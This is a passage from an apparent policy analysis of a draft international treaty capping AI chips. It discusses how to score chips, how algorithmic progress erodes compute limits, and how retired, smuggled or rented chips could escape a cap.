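| Answering one user | Memory bandwidth | 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens per second | 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second | H20, by 1.2 times |

The H20's advantage disappears when many people use the model at the same time. A chip can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for every user, so with enough users arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. In this simplified calculation, which ignores the memory that each conversation needs, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 45 users. The ranking therefore depends on how the owner runs the model as well as on whether the chip is used for training or for answering users.

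A treaty meant to prevent the training of new models could reasonably score chips on arithmetic speed alone, which is roughly the draft's position. A treaty meant to limit how many AI systems a state can run at once would also need to score memory bandwidth. The parties could set a separate limit for each, as the 2026 export rule does, or combine the two in one score. A combined score would require a weight for memory, and a state whose chips had fast memory would want that weight to be low. The US Army had the same difficulty when it weighted tanks against howitzers.

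Networking is even harder to express as a property of a single chip. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so slow links can make a group of fast chips nearly useless for training. The 2022 export rule disregarded a chip's total speed if its links were slow, which allowed exports of the A800. The draft instead uses links to decide which chips to group together.

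Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this dependence as a control. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128, but limit the data entering and leaving each group. The limit would allow enough data to send text to users but too little to train a large model across many groups. The method depends on current training techniques, and Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training might let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together.

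### What better algorithms do to a limit on hardware

A hardware score doesn't measure improvements in the methods developers use to train models. Better methods can let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, just as a better-trained crew got more out of the same tank. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

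Estimates of algorithmic progress from late 2025 differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the innovations made between 2012 and 2023 on small models. Together, these innovations could account for a gain of less than 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Most of the larger gains others had measured came from methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's first author, estimated 16 to 60 times a year in a December 2025 online post about models from 2023 to 2025. He described it as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

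The figures measure slightly different things. Scher's figure covers developers catching up with a capability that someone else has already shown, and it includes training after the main run. Such developers can learn from the output of larger models, so part of this gain might disappear if nobody could build larger models. The table shows how each rate would affect the draft's limits if it continued.

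| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until 10²² operations achieve what 10²⁴ do now | H100s needed after two years to match 16 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11 | 7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 0.06 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 0.004 |

Developers would need no permission for runs below 10²² operations, so the second column shows how long it would take for training that is now illegal to become entirely unmonitored. At 1.5 times a year, the parties could adjust the limits at the draft's review conferences, held every three years, but at 16 times a year the limits would be out of date before the first conference.

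Lowering the limits would subject smaller and smaller owners to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more of them. They think states could still monitor known facilities and track new chips, though at greater cost. Scher and colleagues warn that, at a threefold change per year, consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

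The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on methods for training across scattered sites. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. For training runs above 10²² operations, developers could use only techniques on an approved list.

The draft would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. If that worked, even a limit that counted chips regardless of performance would stop allowing more total computing power once owners had upgraded to the best existing model.

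The CFE Treaty did not restrict research, and even Krause's proposal to restrict tests of new weapons left basic research alone. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and accept it only because they consider the alternative worse. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. But it estimates that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

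A large secret project would probably be noticed by intelligence agencies, but according to the draft, a small one with a few researchers and ordinary computers might not. An inspector who finds 16 H100s can add up their capacity, but has no similar way to measure an unpublished method that makes them as useful as 160.

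## Retired AI chips resold or transferred outside a cap

Under a cap on AI chips, an owner at its limit has to remove an old chip from its count to add a faster one. The old chip usually still works, and the owner can make money by selling it. If the buyer is a state, company or person whose chips the cap does not cover, the old chip stays in use, so the number of working chips in the world rises by one while the capped total stays the same.

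When NATO members passed on surplus tanks under the CFE Treaty, the recipients also had ceilings, so a recipient at its ceiling had to scrap one tank for each it accepted. An uncapped buyer of retired AI chips can add them to its stock without scrapping any.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, the most chips its cap allows. It replaces 25,000 of them with Nvidia Rubin chips, each with about four times an H100's capacity for 16-bit arithmetic. An uncapped company already has 10,000 H100s and wants more. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents.

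| | Capped owner's chips | Capped owner's capacity | Uncapped company's capacity | Combined capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| After, if the owner destroys the 25,000 old chips | 100,000 | 176,000 | 10,000 | 186,000 |
| After, if the owner sells them to the company | 100,000 | 176,000 | 35,000 | 211,000 |

Most of the growth comes from the new chips, but the sale multiplies the buyer's capacity by 3.5. At half their maximum 8-bit speed, the 25,000 used H100s would take about 11 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow for training a model.

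A weighted count would not stop retired chips from being resold or transferred outside the cap, and it could increase their number. Under a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the owner would have to retire about four H100s for each Rubin it bought. If it replaced its whole fleet with 24,750 Rubins, its weighted total would stay the same and its electricity use would fall by more than a third, but 100,000 working H100s would become available to other buyers. However, the owner would have less reason to upgrade because its capacity would not grow.

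### How many old chips could build up

If capped owners keep upgrading, used chips accumulate until they wear out. Suppose one such owner replaces a quarter of its 100,000 chips every year, uncapped buyers take all the old ones, and the performance of new chips doubles every two years. The table shows the results for three lengths of service life.

| Years a chip stays in use in total | Chips held by uncapped buyers | Their capacity as a share of the capped owner's |
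|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50,000 | 17% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 10 | 150,000 | 29% |

If chips last eight years, uncapped buyers end up with as many chips as the cap allows, but their chips are four years behind and have only a quarter of the capacity. Each additional year of service adds less capacity, because the oldest chips are so slow. If performance doubled only every four years, an eight-year life would give uncapped buyers half the capacity instead of a quarter, so resale and transfer matter more when chips improve slowly.

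Even a small share of chips can be a large number, and Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's stock. In this example, the capacity held by uncapped owners doubles every two years, as does the capped owner's.

### What used chips sell for and how long they last

The A100 came out in May 2020, and customers were still renting it in 2026. Hashrate Index, an industry site, lists rental prices of about $1.29 to $3.43 an hour and describes a steady trade in used A100s through resellers, disposal firms and online marketplaces.

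Purchase prices are less clear. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) reports new 40 GB A100s at around $10,000 to $12,000 and refurbished ones at about $7,800, while one Reddit commenter said used cards went for $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that such asking prices do not establish a general discount for used chips. HOBI, a dealer, values retired H100-class chips at $15,000 to $20,000 in its blog post *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*. Dealers benefit from high valuations, and none of these prices shows how many chips change hands. At HOBI's prices, the 25,000 H100s in the example would sell for $375 million to $500 million.

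A large sale of retired chips might lower their price. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that each new generation reduces what buyers will pay for older chips. When too many older chips are sold at once, the price can fall enough for people who could never have afforded new ones to buy them. A cap could cause such a glut by making owners retire chips earlier than they otherwise would, and more uncapped buyers could then afford them.

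According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, H100 rental prices recovered in 2026, although most observers had expected them to drop as newer chips arrived. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Owners have less reason to retire chips during such a shortage, but those who do can easily find a buyer.

SemiAnalysis also recalls that financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, which the analysts thought was too long. The A100's continued use shows that some chips stay commercially useful for that long, but not what proportion do. Chip failures would solve the problem only if they were very common. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, 81 percent would still work four years after a sale, and at 10 percent a year, 66 percent would.

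The potential supply is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Nearly 4 million of these are Google's own TPUs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that such specialised chips are typically tied to one company's platform, so they would probably be harder to resell than Nvidia's. The five companies' total therefore overstates how many usable chips a cap would release, but the number would still reach millions over several years.

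### Chips that have reached restricted buyers

Export controls already restrict some buyers' access to advanced chips. The flow of chips from unrestricted buyers to restricted ones gives some idea of how well a ban on transfers to uncapped actors would work.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

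Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle, which gave 700,000. The final estimate combines the two. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

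Two cases account for most of the documented total, and neither is settled:

- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through another company. The indictment explicitly claims that $510 million worth reached China.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia's own check found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

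A smaller case involving 1,776 H100s and the company Hao Global ended in a plea deal, which indicates that those chips reached China.

The yearly estimates also show how a plain count can understate a flow of this kind.

| Year | Chips smuggled to China | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.9 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.7 |

The number of chips rose by about two-thirds while their capacity tripled, because smugglers moved from H100s to the newer B200s and B300s.

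This evidence covers chips diverted from the supply chain, mostly new ones, rather than retired chips. It suggests that restricted buyers prefer the latest models when they can get them. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If a cap came with tight controls on new chips, used ones would be the obvious substitute. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors there in 2024, so a trade in used chips could build on an existing sales network.

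Restricted buyers can also use chips without importing them. American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in other countries, subject to some checks. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing capacity, or 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies' chips and remote rental. Chinese companies had acquired only about 1.1 million through official channels.

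### Chips without a known owner

A rule on resale depends on knowing who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips into three groups. They call the units chips, but the totals match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may differ.

| Group | Millions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
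| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

Epoch AI has not worked out which company owns which chips in the Chinese group. According to Epoch AI, the "other" group includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, computing projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research laboratories. Smuggled chips probably started in this group too, since intermediaries bought them.

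Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group, which inflated that group by about 1 million H100-equivalents, an error about as large as the estimate itself.

Even for the 15.7 million, tracing is limited. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the data come mainly from the revenue chip suppliers report when they deliver hardware. A later sale between owners brings the supplier no revenue, so this method would probably miss it. The records also begin in 2022, more than a year after the first A100s went on sale. Most of the chips are traced only to an owner, since Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of them.

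### Whether old chips use too much power to matter

The cost of electricity is unlikely to drive old chips out of use. An H100 draws 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre as a whole draws roughly twice as much as its chips. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100 would cost about 14 cents an hour, or $1,230 a year, compared with a purchase price of $15,000 or more. An A100 draws less power than an H100, so its electricity would cost at most about a tenth of the lowest rental price that Hashrate Index found.

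The objection is stronger where electricity is scarce, because Rubins provide more computing capacity than H100s from the same supply. Anyone free to buy Rubins would have good reason to prefer them, but a buyer who cannot get new chips has to choose between old ones and none.

High power use makes a large stock of old chips easier to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, the power needed for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

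Whether sites that small matter depends on the training limit. A thousand A100s running 16-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed would take about 74 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and the electricity would cost no more than $250,000. Old chips could therefore break the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues cheaply. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits of 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same chips about 200 years. The power objection is reasonable for limits that high, at least until better training methods make smaller runs more capable.

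### Counting a chip until its destruction

Under Article V of the draft treaty, a broken, surplus or decommissioned chip still counts as a working one until the agreement's technical body certifies its destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without supervision, and they need permission to sell salvaged parts. The CFE Treaty was looser, since it let states keep a scrapped tank's engine and sights and exempted a small number of decommissioned items from the count.

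If an item cap included this rule, the owner in the first example would have to destroy 25,000 H100s in front of inspectors before installing 25,000 Rubins. The main advantage is that inspectors would deal with an owner they already know rather than having to find a buyer. The parties would need approved methods of destruction, enough inspectors to prevent a backlog, and a policy for owners who lose hundreds of millions of dollars in resale income. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for unmonitored use. Buying working chips would cost much more.

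Destroying retired chips also wastes hardware that a university or hospital could use. Moving the chips to another monitored facility would avoid the waste, but under an item cap the new owner would need room in its own allowance.

### Registers and approved transfers

Inspectors can notice a missing chip only if they have a record of it. The draft gives states 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, including the location, type and number of chips and their serial numbers where available. States must then update the register at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before transferring chips, and the technical body must approve each transfer. Inspectors may watch the transfers.

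Smaller sets of chips stay off the register, and states need only make reasonable efforts to monitor their sale. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and sale but expected few loose chips to remain once states had recorded the larger clusters. An item cap could leave more loose chips than they expected by pushing many used chips towards small buyers. Registering every sale would cover these chips, but resellers and repair shops would then have to report, along with manufacturers and data centres.

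The draft sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between parties and a presumption of denial for sales to anyone outside. Only three of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include export controls on AI chips, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade. The smuggling estimates suggest that without such measures, some chips would still be smuggled out despite a ban. The ban would also work better as more states joined, because there would be fewer places outside the agreement where used chips could lawfully be sent.

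A state could join, collect used chips and then leave. To prevent this, the draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the state must hand over its covered clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed.

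The draft would also let its executive council limit yearly chip production to what is needed to replace ageing chips and allow modest expansion. If owners sell the replaced chips instead of taking them out of use, production meant for replacement adds to the world's stock.

### Location checks and remote rental

If chips could report their location, inspectors would not have to rely on paperwork after a sale. Scher and colleagues say that a software update could add this ability, using security features in modern AI hardware. But current chips lack the tracking software, owners could decline the update, and a determined state could probably defeat the tracking. The draft would bundle tracking with security patches so that more owners install it, though this would work better on ordinary owners than on governments.

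Controls in the chips themselves are an awkward remedy for chips about to retire, because the oldest chips are the least likely to have the necessary features. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop robust controls of this kind. They think engineers could add them to existing chips in another one or two years if states were already tracking those chips. Controls that manufacturers build into new chips would help with resale only when those chips retire several years later.

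Remote rental raises a different problem because the chip stays in its owner's count while someone else uses it. The draft lets outsiders rent chips in member states because inspectors would monitor what the chips do. It mentions a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. Koopmanschap and Barten list the draft as the only one of the eight proposals that restricts cloud access for non-members. Two others would make cloud companies check who their customers are.

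If a cap did not include monitoring of chip use, a capped company could also sell its old chips to an uncapped cloud company and rent them back, making room under its cap without losing any computing capacity. Renting is already normal in the industry, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use. A cap on ownership would therefore have to count rented chips against the company that uses them, and inspectors would need to see rental contracts as well as serial numbers.
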